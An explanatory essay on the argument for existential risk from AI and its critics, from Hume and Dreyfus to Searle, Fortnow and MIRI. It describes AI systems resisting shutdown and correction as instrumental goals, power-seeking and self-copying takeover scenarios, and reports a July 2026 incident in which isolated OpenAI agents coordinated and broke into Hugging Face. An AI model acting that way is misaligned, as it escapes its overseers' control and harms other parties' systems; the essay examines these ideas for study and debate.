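# Intelligence, Value and AI Risk: The Dispute Between Rationalist Thinkers and Their Critics

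## The argument for AI risk and the objections to it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems could drive humanity extinct or leave it permanently without control of its own future. Much of the case for taking this risk seriously came from the rationalist community, a movement that grew around a few blogs in the 2000s and first became prominent in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its central figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher whom the journalist Singal describes in *Will AI Kill You?* as a defector from the optimists' camp. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. According to *A Brief History of LessWrong*, he and Robin Hanson began writing in 2006 on a group blog, Overcoming Bias, about how to correct errors such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. In 2009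 Yudkowsky moved to his own site, LessWrong, and filled it with daily essays on reasoning.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has close ties to this movement but did not emerge from it. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which opened in 2005 and closed in 2024, and academic philosophers usually quote his version of the risk argument. *Timeline of the rationality community* lists him with Yudkowsky and Hanson among the early contributors to Overcoming Bias.

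The computer scientist Cal Newport has argued that AI executives who talk in apocalyptic tones are talking the way rationalists always have, and that their tone doesn't show they have evidence the rest of us lack. Singal reports this claim in order to attack it. Newport may well be right about the executives, but his point is about how far to trust them, and readers can check the argument for AI risk without trusting anyone.

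### The argument in five steps

1. Machines may come to far exceed human capability. The extreme case is a superintelligence, a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field of thought.
2. Capability does not fix goals. More or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning whatever an agent pursues for its own sake (the orthogonality thesis).
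3. Most final goals give an agent reasons to gain resources and to resist interference, because both help with almost anything else (instrumental convergence).
4. Nobody yet knows how to specify the goals that people would want such a system to have, or how to verify which goals it has ended up with.
5. So losing control of such a system is a serious possibility.

The case for step 1 starts with the brain's physical limits. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, notes that neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second and that the brain must fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Computers face none of these constraints. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) adds evidence from an existing system, the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which went in three days from knowing nothing about the game to playing it better than any human.

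Carlsmith finds a popular shorter argument for AI risk suggestive but far from airtight. It holds that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are smarter, so smarter machines could control the fate of humans. But chimpanzees are much smarter than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces their machines. Step 4 is about how much that control helps.

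MIRI illustrates step 3 with the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because captures help it win, not because it hates its opponent. Similarly, a machine with a goal in the wider world is more likely to reach it if the machine keeps running and nobody changes the goal, so shutdown and correction become obstacles even if the machine has no survival instinct. This argument assumes an agent that plans towards a goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) reports Eric Drexler's view that a highly automated research process could become superhuman without containing such an agent. The usual reply is that somebody will build one anyway, because a tool that can act on its own is worth more commercially than one that can't. MIRI goes further, arguing that solving problems over a long horizon is essentially the same as goal-directed behaviour, since both require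 finding ways around obstacles.

### What the argument means by intelligence

Steps 1 and 2 use "intelligence" in a narrow sense. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses it to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had earlier defined it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Everitt and colleagues explain that this definition suits people who worry about control because, if two agents in the same environment have incompatible goals, the one that scores much higher will typically get its way. Carlsmith uses the word more loosely, for a cluster of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating. He grants that this cluster has many dimensions but thinks comparison is still possible, just as a mansion can be preferable to a shack even though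 houses differ in many ways.

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into predicting and steering. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the two behave differently as a mind improves. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain is 80% likely. If its reward is the probability it gave to whatever happened, an honest forecast gets an average reward of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while a false claim of certainty gets 0.80, so the rule encourages overconfidence. If the reward is instead the logarithm of that probability, the average for a stated probability *p* is 0.8 ln *p* + 0.2 ln(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.8. The logarithmic rule thus rewards honest forecasts, and forecasts can be checked against what happens. Two minds that start from the same information and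 keep improving at prediction will therefore tend to agree.

Steering isn't tied to the facts in this way. Two skilled generals on opposite sides of a war may forecast the same battle and want opposite results, and scoring their forecasts against the facts wouldn't settle what either should want. I think this shows only that no rule for scoring predictions determines which goal to pursue. A real learning process might still tend to produce certain goals as it learns to predict well, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that real AI systems don't have cleanly separate parts for prediction and steering.

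In everyday use, "intelligence" often means more than it does in the argument for AI risk. *There is a fundamental link between prediction and intelligence* (2023) quotes a definition, signed by 52 experts in 1994, that includes the ability to "comprehend complex ideas" alongside reasoning and planning. Ordinary speakers often add judgement and some sense of what is worth doing. Someone who plans a fraud flawlessly is clever, but few people would call him wise. In the argument's sense, his choice of goal doesn't make him any less intelligent. Bostrom says we can't assume that a superintelligence would share the values people associate with wisdom, such as scientific curiosity, humility and concern for others.

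Stuart Armstrong, in *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, thought that the word "intelligence" had too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be a better term. Hardly anyone is startled to hear that a very efficient system might pursue something worthless, so part of the resistance to step 2 comes from the word "intelligence". But a critic can accept "efficiency" throughout and still doubt that a system could become efficient at everything, including dealing with people, without acquiring the understanding that the narrow definition leaves out.

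### Where the objections strike

Two groups of critics dispute step 1. One holds that computation, however fast, is not intelligence, because a program can process symbols without understanding anything. The other holds that intelligence is not a single quantity, so "far more intelligent than a human" has no clear meaning and progress in one ability need not carry over to the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* that they use the word for what a machine can do, however it does it. A machine that did world-class science thousands of times faster than people would have enormous effects, whether or not we called it intelligent. This reply settles the dispute over what to call such a machine, but it doesn't show that a machine without real understanding, or without a single general ability, could do the science.

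Critics of step 2 say that values depend on understanding. They think a mind that came to understand the world and the people in it far better than we do would see that some aims are worthless and stop pursuing them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in a remark quoted at the start of *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, complains that anyone who accepts the practical version of the thesis can no longer regard education as a route to moral improvement.

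The projection charge is an objection to step 3. Critics say that risk thinkers have ascribed to machines a wish to dominate that belongs to humans, to companies or to the thinkers themselves. Defenders answer that no such wish appears in step 3, and in *Instrumental Convergence* Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the danger to "not malice, but indifference".

Step 4 has opponents too, but they argue from how developers make these systems, which takes some explaining.

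A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts as a neural network, an enormous set of adjustable numbers with random starting values. In pretraining, developers run it through vast amounts of text and have it predict each next word or part of a word. After every guess, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the numbers so that the correct continuation would have received a higher probability, using the logarithmic score described above. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice. Developers then fine-tune it on examples, mostly conversations in which an assistant replies the way they want, so it learns to reply that way. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, these are scored, and the procedure makes behaviour that scored well more likely. The score may reflect human raters' preferences (reinforcement learning from human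 feedback) or come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Developers increasingly look for gains in the refinements after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an international scientific assessment.

Nobody writes a final goal into the network at any stage. MIRI says that developers grow AI systems rather than design them, and it bases step 4 largely on this fact. Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same good behaviour. MIRI compares the process to training a tiger not to eat you, which teaches the tiger some associations but doesn't make it share your wish to survive.

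### Possible, likely, expected

People on both sides often treat three different claims as one. The weakest is that a superintelligence with bad goals is possible, which is a claim about conceivable minds. A stronger claim is that such a system is likely, which depends on what people build and when, and on what they do to prevent it. The third is that current methods, meaning pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as companies practise them, would produce one. This could be true even if disaster were unlikely, for instance because governments halted the work in time.

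The orthogonality thesis supports only the first claim, as its defenders acknowledge. Bostrom writes in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that any particular goal would be easy to install. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write in *Orthogonality* that any given training method will make some preferences easier to instil than others, and that which ones is a separate question. Even so, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses advocates of defending only the logical possibility when challenged, then reasoning as though intelligence and motivation had almost no relation in practice.

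This point has some merit. Bostrom writes in his paper that a machine that values only the decimals of pi is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare. That is plausible if a programmer has to write the goal down, since pi is much easier to define. It is much less obvious for a network that was trained on a large body of human writing and never given a written goal. The case that such systems are likely to have the wrong goals needs a new basis. MIRI offers one in an analogy with evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced creatures with a taste for sugar. On this view, training produces rough stand-ins for the intended goal, and these diverge from it once the system is capable enough to find new options.

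The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds a similar slide in step 3, from the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals to the claim that the agent will pursue power. The second doesn't follow from the first, because agents usually care about several things at once. Thorstad has plenty of use for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The risk argument needs a still stronger claim, that many kinds of agent would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments don't establish this.

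I find the distinction convincing, though the bank example assumes the point in dispute. Thorstad stays out of the bank because he has other values that weigh against the money, and the question in step 4 is whether a trained machine would have such values, strongly enough. As a small demonstration, he told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This counts against the old picture of a literal-minded machine that misreads its instructions, but it is weak evidence about what a system would do. MIRI had already granted that a model can answer an ethics test as its developers wish, and maintained that this doesn't show it has human values.

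In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep isolated from one another found ways to communicate and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. Singal interprets this as single-minded pursuit of a task rather than malice. Models of that generation could presumably have explained why breaking into another company's systems is wrong, so the incident suggests a gap between what models say and what they do.

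People who accept the outline of the argument disagree enormously about how likely catastrophe is. Carlsmith splits the argument into six premises, each conditional on the ones before, and multiplies their probabilities. In 2021 he put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he put it above 10%. Someone can reach the lower figure while finding every premise more likely than not, since six premises at 60% each multiply to just under 5%. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, because MIRI's depends on that condition and has no 2070 deadline, but most of the gap comes from how each side pictures the problem. Carlsmith thinks a series of things all have to go wrong, whereas MIRI thinks events could take a great many routes and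 most of them end in extinction. For that reason MIRI calls extinction the "expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like present methods.

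## Can computation amount to intelligence? Objections from 1965

Critics attacked step 1 of the five-step argument, the claim that machines may come to far exceed human capability, long before anyone wrote the argument down. They thought computation falls short of intelligence, but they disagreed about what it lacks. Some denied that a computer could perform certain tasks, some that it could understand what it was doing, and some that it could want anything. Only a limit on performance would remove the danger directly, because a machine without understanding or desires could still do great harm if it acted effectively.

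### Dreyfus on what rules leave out

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and discover and prove an important mathematical theorem. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared such forecasts with what programs had actually done. The chess program by Simon, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw had lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. A geometry program had won praise for a "new" proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, but historians credit that proof to Pappus, around AD 300. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, with little success.

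Dreyfus wrote the paper for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that had hired him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there. According to Brey (2001), Dreyfus concluded that Newell and Simon had shown that computers can solve certain types of problem, but nothing about intelligence itself.

Dreyfus traced the failures to a common cause. Programs could only handle facts that somebody had stated separately and unambiguously, but people constantly deal with situations where nobody can list the relevant facts beforehand. His example was betting on a horse race. A bettor normally looks at the horse's age, jockey and record, but the result may depend on the horse's allergy to goldenrod or on a fight the jockey has just had with the owner. A program that checks every possibly relevant fact will never finish. If it skips some to save time, it will sometimes skip the one that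 matters. He thought people avoid this problem because they hold such possibilities at the edge of awareness without examining each one.

A second program added to pick out the relevant facts would need its own way of telling the essential from the inessential, and so would any program above it, unless a programmer supplied the distinction. Dreyfus argued that people make this distinction based on their needs, which are often vague until they find something that satisfies them.

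He found a related problem in language. The meaning of a word depends on its context, and the context gets its meaning from the words, so a program that must settle every meaning before going on will get stuck in a loop. The problem arises even in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on its defenders, the stage of the game and who is attacking, and some of these depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. A human player defines "danger" only as precisely as the next move requires.

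Dreyfus later extended the argument to the body. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that everyday skill depends on a background that people have because they have bodies and human needs, and that no list of facts could replace this background.

Dreyfus's objection is about performance. He describes human experience at length, but uses it to predict where computers will fail. He expected them to do well at rote association and simple formal problems such as checkers, but to have only limited success with chess, go and difficult proofs. He called translating natural language and recognising varied or distorted patterns "totally intractable" for digital computers.

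Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, complained in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that Dreyfus kept treating his inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as a reason to believe that none could. The warning proved fair, though Papert's colleagues couldn't say how to write the missing algorithms either.

### What became of the predictions

The history of computer chess counts against Dreyfus. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions and scoring them with a formula that its engineers had written and tuned. It was roughly the kind of rule-based program Dreyfus had in mind, though it succeeded thirty years after Simon's deadline.

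Go is a better case for Dreyfus. No program that relied on hand-written knowledge and search ever beat a professional on even terms on a full-sized board. The systems that did had learned to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and mastered the game in three days by playing against itself. Through training, it learned the distinction between essential and inessential features of a position that Dreyfus thought a programmer would always have to supply.

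Language models escape his circle in a similar way. A model represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers, and in each of many layers it adjusts these lists using the others. It therefore interprets words and their context together, rather than fixing the meaning of each word before moving on. People now routinely use trained networks for translation and for recognizing distorted patterns.

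Dreyfus's arguments therefore supported a narrower claim than the one he made. They give good reasons to think that nobody could write down what a person relies on in a conversation as explicit rules over separately stated facts. That claim has held up well, and developers made progress largely by giving up the attempt. But his conclusion covered digital computers in general. He thought that handling everyday situations would require a different kind of machine, closer to one imagined by the engineer Claude Shannon, that worked naturally with patterns and vague similarities. A trained network fits Shannon's description fairly well and runs on a digital computer. In the introduction to a new edition in 1992, called *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus presented his book as "a view of a bygone period of history".

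The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents is a recent example of the open-ended problem solving he thought out of reach, since no programmer could have given the agents a list of the facts that would matter. But the break-in took place entirely inside computers, where an agent can try things quickly and see the results at once, so it is little evidence of how such systems would cope elsewhere.

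The argument from the body is harder to judge. A language model converses and translates without a body, which suggests that those skills don't require one. A defender of Dreyfus can answer that people with bodies wrote the text the model learned from, so it relies on a background it could never have acquired alone. That may be true, but a background acquired from text is enough for performance if it works.

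### Weizenbaum on calculation and judgement

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, became known in the 1960s for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist in conversation. He later turned into one of his field's harshest critics. *Judging Computation* quotes him as saying that the behaviour of German academics under Hitler weighed on him, and that as a native of Germany he couldn't sit by and watch MIT behave the same way.

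His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes deciding from choosing. According to the entry on the book in Just Tech, a Social Science Research Council website, deciding is a computation that someone could eventually program, while choosing comes from judgement, which includes emotions and other things that calculation leaves out.

The AI pioneer John McCarthy took the book to mean that computers can't be made to reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, denied having said so and quoted his own statement that he could see no way to limit the intelligence a computer might in principle attain. He argued that a computer acquires its knowledge of the world through a history quite unlike a human upbringing, so its intelligence will always be foreign to a range of human affairs. A passage from the book that Today in Science History reproduces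 in *Joesph Weizenbaum Quotes* calls a computer's intelligence "alien to genuine human problems and concerns", however great it becomes.

According to *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum concluded from this that computers ought not to be given judicial decisions or psychiatric judgements, though he accepted that they can make them. McCarthy saw no objection to a machine therapist if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what the patient loses in the process. He said a surgeon has to see the patient as an object while operating, but should still keep the whole person in mind. He feared that a machine therapist would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects, which he would not call a cure.

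Weizenbaum leaves open how well a computer could perform, but he denies that it could fully understand certain human matters. He doesn't address whether it could want anything. A successful machine therapist wouldn't refute him, because he never said one was impossible. His view is also much less comforting than people who quote him against AI risk may suppose. An intelligence that has no known upper bound and stays alien to human concerns is very close to what steps 1 and 2 describe. Refusing to give it control of courts and clinics would deny it some power, but the risk argument is partly about systems that gain resources nobody chose to give them.

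In a 1985 interview, Weizenbaum went further and said that computers cannot, in principle, ask value-laden questions. This sounds like a limit on performance, but a present-day language model can produce a page of such questions on request, some of them good. Defending his claim therefore requires saying that the model isn't really asking, which is a claim about understanding rather than performance.

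### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle made the best-known argument for a claim of this type in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He argued against "strong AI", the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has other mental states. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale had written a program that answered questions about stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate it, a person will say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could give such answers because it held a stock of information about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI said that it understood the story. Searle asked what it would be like to do the program's work himself:

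1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing.
2. He receives a second batch, along with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He identifies the symbols purely by their shapes.
3. A third batch arrives, with further rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to which shapes.
4. The people outside call these batches "a script", "a story" and "questions". They call his output "answers" and the English rules "the program". He knows none of this.
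5. The rules improve and so does his skill at following them, until nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.

At the end he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He has everything a computer would have from running the same program, so running the program can't be enough for understanding. In Searle's terms, a program has syntax, which is a set of rules for handling symbols by their form, but it has no semantics, so nothing in it makes the symbols stand for hamburgers or anything else.

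AI researchers replied to Searle that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that any understanding inside a person's head must be understanding that the person has. Memorised rules good enough for fluent conversation might support a process that kept track of restaurants and hamburgers without the man being aware of it. Searle found this idea absurd, but the scale of the task makes his reaction hard to trust. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, all used at each step, performs very roughly 100 billion multiplications for each word or part of a word. A person doing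 one multiplication a second would need more than 3,000 years to produce a single word. Speed makes no difference to Searle's principle, but nobody has experience of a task this long to draw on when they imagine what goes on in the room.

Others proposed connecting the computer to a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot, still matching symbols by their shapes. Some of the symbols now come from the camera and others move the legs, but he doesn't know that. He concluded that such a robot would have no beliefs or intentions of any kind, so his argument applies to wanting as well as understanding.

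Another proposal was to have a computer simulate every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined replacing the computer with a man who opens and closes valves in a vast system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system produces answers in Chinese, but he thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand them. He argued that the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the causal powers through which a brain produces mental states. He accepted that machines can think, since brains are machines, and he treated it as an empirical question whether another material could have these powers. But he never said which powers they are, so nobody can check whether a given computer has them.

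Unlike Dreyfus's predictions, the argument doesn't depend on the programs of its time. Searle meant it to cover anything that works by formal operations on symbols. It applies equally whether a programmer wrote the rules that the man in the room follows or a training process produced them. To make the argument this general, Searle concedes in the fifth step that the machine performs perfectly.

### Whether a dangerous planner has to understand

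Suppose the people outside the room ask, in Chinese, how to break into a bank's computers instead of asking about hamburgers. If the answers are as good as an expert's, they will work even though the man inside doesn't understand Chinese. The functional reply to this whole family of objections is that a system that reliably finds effective plans is dangerous whether or not it understands them.

The reply works against Searle because he had already granted that a computer could behave as if it were intelligent. It doesn't answer Dreyfus, who denied that a computer without the human background could reliably find effective plans. Only results could show whether he was right, and so far they have mostly contradicted him.

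He may still have a point about the word "reliably". Perhaps understanding is what lets people cope with changes they have never met before. A system without it might then match experts on familiar problems but fail on unfamiliar ones, and "it doesn't understand" would help predict where it will fail. Errors also add up. A plan with 20 steps, each of which works 95% of the time, succeeds only about 36% of the time if a single failure ruins it. That may be enough for a thief who can try again every day. Taking lasting control of the world against resistance would presumably involve many more steps, some of which allow no second attempt, so it would require much greater reliability or an ability to recover from mistakes.

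The reply also leaves out the step between having a plan and carrying it out. The man in the room hands back his symbols and waits, and someone outside has to decide to rob the bank. People could misuse such a machine terribly, but they would lose control to it only if it kept acting towards some end of its own accord. More recent critics have concentrated on whether computation can produce such behaviour.

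### Rao on computing power and agency

In a 2022 essay, the writer Venkatesh Rao attacked what he calls hyperanthropomorphism, the habit of picturing a future AI as a human-like agent scaled up without limit. Discussing the essay with readers of his newsletter, Contraptions, he said that people who picture AI this way assume more computing power would increase every aspect of agency together. Rao thinks agency comes from finding one's way through experience of a world, and that an agent with a hundred times as much computation would not be a hundred times as effective. He suspects that the returns level off and that humans are already near the plateau, which might be why evolution hasn't produced anything smarter.

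Like Dreyfus, Rao makes a claim about performance, so if he is right the danger shrinks. It is easy to accept that intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to computation, but the risk argument requires only that a machine's advantage be large enough. A hundredfold increase in computation could be decisive even if it raised intelligence far less than a hundredfold. A plateau in intelligence would matter more, but his evidence for one is thin. Evolution could have stopped because brains reached physical limits that computers don't share, even though much more intelligence would still have been useful.

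His readers answered that a machine wouldn't need to be smarter than people. One asked him to imagine AIs that run essentially the same algorithms as the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann, a hundred times faster and in billions of copies. Another argued that people fail to seize governments mainly because they can't coordinate with others without getting arrested, whereas a program can copy itself. This reader suggested, as a lower bound on the damage, that copies of an ordinary human hacker could encrypt the hard disks of most of the world's computers.

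Rao treated all this as normal engineering risk, like reactor meltdowns and chemical leaks. The reader objected that people survive a meltdown and change the next design, but could hardly study what went wrong after losing nearly every computer. Rao's own comparisons don't help his case much. He said that "aligning" a fully capable, embodied AI would be closer to aligning with sharks or with the virus that causes Covid-19, which has killed millions of people.

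The argument from copying gets around the plateau, but it assumes a lot, since copies need hardware and defenders can run copies too. The Hugging Face incident showed that AI systems can coordinate in practice, but the harm was much closer to the ordinary accident Rao describes than to the catastrophe his reader describes.

### Whether Stockfish wants to win

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow responded to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. He writes that a computer follows simple instructions and has no wants or desires. He grants that simple instructions can have enormously complicated results. Rice's theorem, a basic result in the theory of computation, implies that no general procedure can determine from a program's code what the program will do, except in trivial respects. But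 Fortnow thinks we shouldn't mistake our failure to understand a program for agency in it. If an AI seems to pursue goals, he writes, that is "a property of its training". He worries more about people misusing AI or trusting it too much.

Readers of the blog asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. If they don't, the fact that a system is built from simple operations doesn't prove that it has no wants. Fortnow could avoid that dispute, since his main point is about where the behaviour comes from, but his opponents agree with him about that. MIRI's case for step 4 is that training produces goal-directed behaviour which nobody chose. Such behaviour can be dangerous even in a system with no desires of its own, such as a heat-seeking missile.

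Fortnow's stronger complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares first argue that we can reason about an AI as though it had wants, then spend the book's following chapters treating it as something that has preferences and acts in its own interest. That "as though" reasoning is useful, but it can lead us to assume human traits that nobody has argued for.

Yudkowsky and Soares had asked whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win. Their answer, quoted by the philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu in a November 2025 essay in The Hinternet, is "That's between you and your dictionary." Whatever word one prefers, the program will find strong moves and exploit its opponent's weak ones. One of Fortnow's readers connected this to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a system's behavior by attributing beliefs and goals to it. Stockfish's opponents do this all the time, because they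 could not hope to work through its calculations by hand.

Smith-Ruiu thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are being evasive. He accuses AI "enthusiasts", among whom he counts people terrified of the technology, of first predicting that AI will develop malign intentions and then retreating to the view that it doesn't matter whether AI has intentions. This history is doubtful, since Bostrom was already defining intelligence as means-end skill in 2012, and Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the danger to AI's indifference, not malice. But Smith-Ruiu also claims, independently of the history, that it matters for prediction whether an AI is conscious and truly wants things, or more fully, whether it is what Descartes called a thing that doubts, understands, wills and refuses, among much else.

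Stockfish offers some support for this. A person who badly wants to win might distract the opponent or object when somebody tips over the board. Stockfish will do nothing to stop a user from closing the program, because it searches only through chess moves, so anyone who took "it wants to win" literally would expect too much of it. But that mistake concerns the range of actions and outcomes the system takes into account, which people can investigate without settling whether it is conscious. OpenAI's agents had a much wider range than Stockfish, and people could see that the agents needed closer watching than a chess program without knowing whether they had experiences.

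Consciousness would make a difference of its own if it let a system doubt its goal and refuse it. The system could then depart from its training in ways that nobody could predict from its past behaviour. That would be a reason for hope if the training had gone wrong, but alarming otherwise.

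## How capability and goals came to be treated as separable, 1996–2014

The question of whether a mind could reason its way out of its own goals is much older than AI. Most defenders of the orthogonality thesis start from the Scottish philosopher David Hume's answer. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, which began to appear in 1739, he argued that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Someone who learns that it is sunny will go outside only if she also wants warmth or light, and knowing the weather doesn't give her that want. Hume concluded that there is nothing irrational in preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". A man with that preference would be monstrous, but he needn't be wrong about any fact or about how to get what he wants.

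Hume also noticed that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. He thought that no collection of facts yields an "ought" unless the premises already contain one. This claim about logic is easily confused with his claim about motivation, but it doesn't settle whether facts can motivate. Even if no fact entails a duty, creatures might be made so that learning certain facts, such as that a stranger is in pain, reliably makes them care. Whether a machine would be like that depends on how people build it.

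### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In the 1990s Yudkowsky expected nearly the opposite of what he is now known for. In November 1996, when he was seventeen, he told a mailing list about his web page on the singularity, the arrival of smarter-than-human minds, in a post titled *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*. The page offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to reach the singularity "as fast as possible". Six weeks later, in *Re: Goal-based AI*, he gave this advice on building such minds: "program 'em right, give 'em ethics instead of emotion, and let 'em loose". A correspondent objected that nobody had adequately explained the difference between ethics and emotion. Yudkowsky replied that he had exact definitions distinguishing a goal system that justifies itself from a set of priorities that evolved.

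By 1997 he had an argument for this confidence, which he describes in *That Tiny Note of Discord*. He believed that any superintelligence would automatically do what was right, and would understand it better than people could. He admitted that he didn't know what morality ultimately was, but his argument was a kind of bet that didn't require him to know. He reasoned that if life has no meaning, nothing anybody does matters, so we can ignore that case. If it has one, a superintelligence will discover it and feel compelled to act on it.

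He later found a fault in the last step, where he had assumed that if something is right, some argument for it must compel every possible mind. But an act could be right and a machine could still be indifferent to every argument for it. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he says his embarrassing error was taking "a mysterious view of morality".

Yudkowsky gradually gave up the view that intelligence brings benevolence with it. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* described the design features that a benevolent AI would need, but according to his 2008 essay *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he regarded such a design as a precaution. In 2001 he was still unsure whether there could be a superintelligence that turned everything within its reach into paperclips.

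He changed his mind because of a plot device in a science-fiction story he was trying to write. The device was a physical effect that forces a particular outcome by constraining the events that lead up to it, without any thinking. He had already been contrasting human intelligence with natural selection, and the device gave him another example to compare them with. He decided that all three squeeze the future "into a narrow region of the possible", and he called anything that does this an optimisation process.

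He pictured a mind of this kind as taking in information and using a model to link possible actions to their outcomes. A utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, then ranks the outcomes. With a different utility function, the same machinery would steer the future toward different outcomes. He later concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have pointlessly wiped out humanity, converting everything it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

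Much of this change came from redefining intelligence as steering. In December 1996, in *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky had defined smartness by what a mind finds obvious and what it can invent and comprehend. That definition makes it natural to expect a great intelligence to comprehend morality along with everything else. If intelligence is steering, that expectation loses its support, since natural selection steers without comprehending anything. A critic who keeps the older definition has no reason to accept Yudkowsky's conclusion, but must explain why a machine couldn't steer well without comprehending what makes an outcome good.

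Some readers of the 2008 essay weren't convinced. One, writing as Roko, objected that not every mind works by scoring outcomes, and that his own didn't. He described a program that outputs A, then B, then A again for ever, and said that it had no utility function. Another reader gave it one that scores 1 if A and B alternate and 0 otherwise. Roko answered that if the score may depend on the whole history of the universe, then every agent trivially maximises something. A description that fits every agent can't help anyone predict what a particular agent will do. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not maximisers of this kind, but thought the essay's insight still held, which it does for machines with the structure he had pictured.

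### The orthogonality thesis

In 2012 Bostrom named the idea the orthogonality thesis and gave it its standard wording: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He meant that an agent could in principle have "more or less any final goal", however intelligent or unintelligent it was. Orthogonal means at right angles, and he pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where nearly every point represents an agent that could exist.

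The phrase "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system lacks the memory for a complicated goal. A system may also need some intelligence before its goals can guide its decisions, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis also depends on treating intelligence as instrumental rationality. Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how little this definition requires. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday, so he will choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because a man who planned brilliantly around it would still be intelligent by Bostrom's definition. The narrow definition makes the thesis easier to defend, but the thesis therefore does not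 settle whether a fully reasonable being could devote itself to paperclips.

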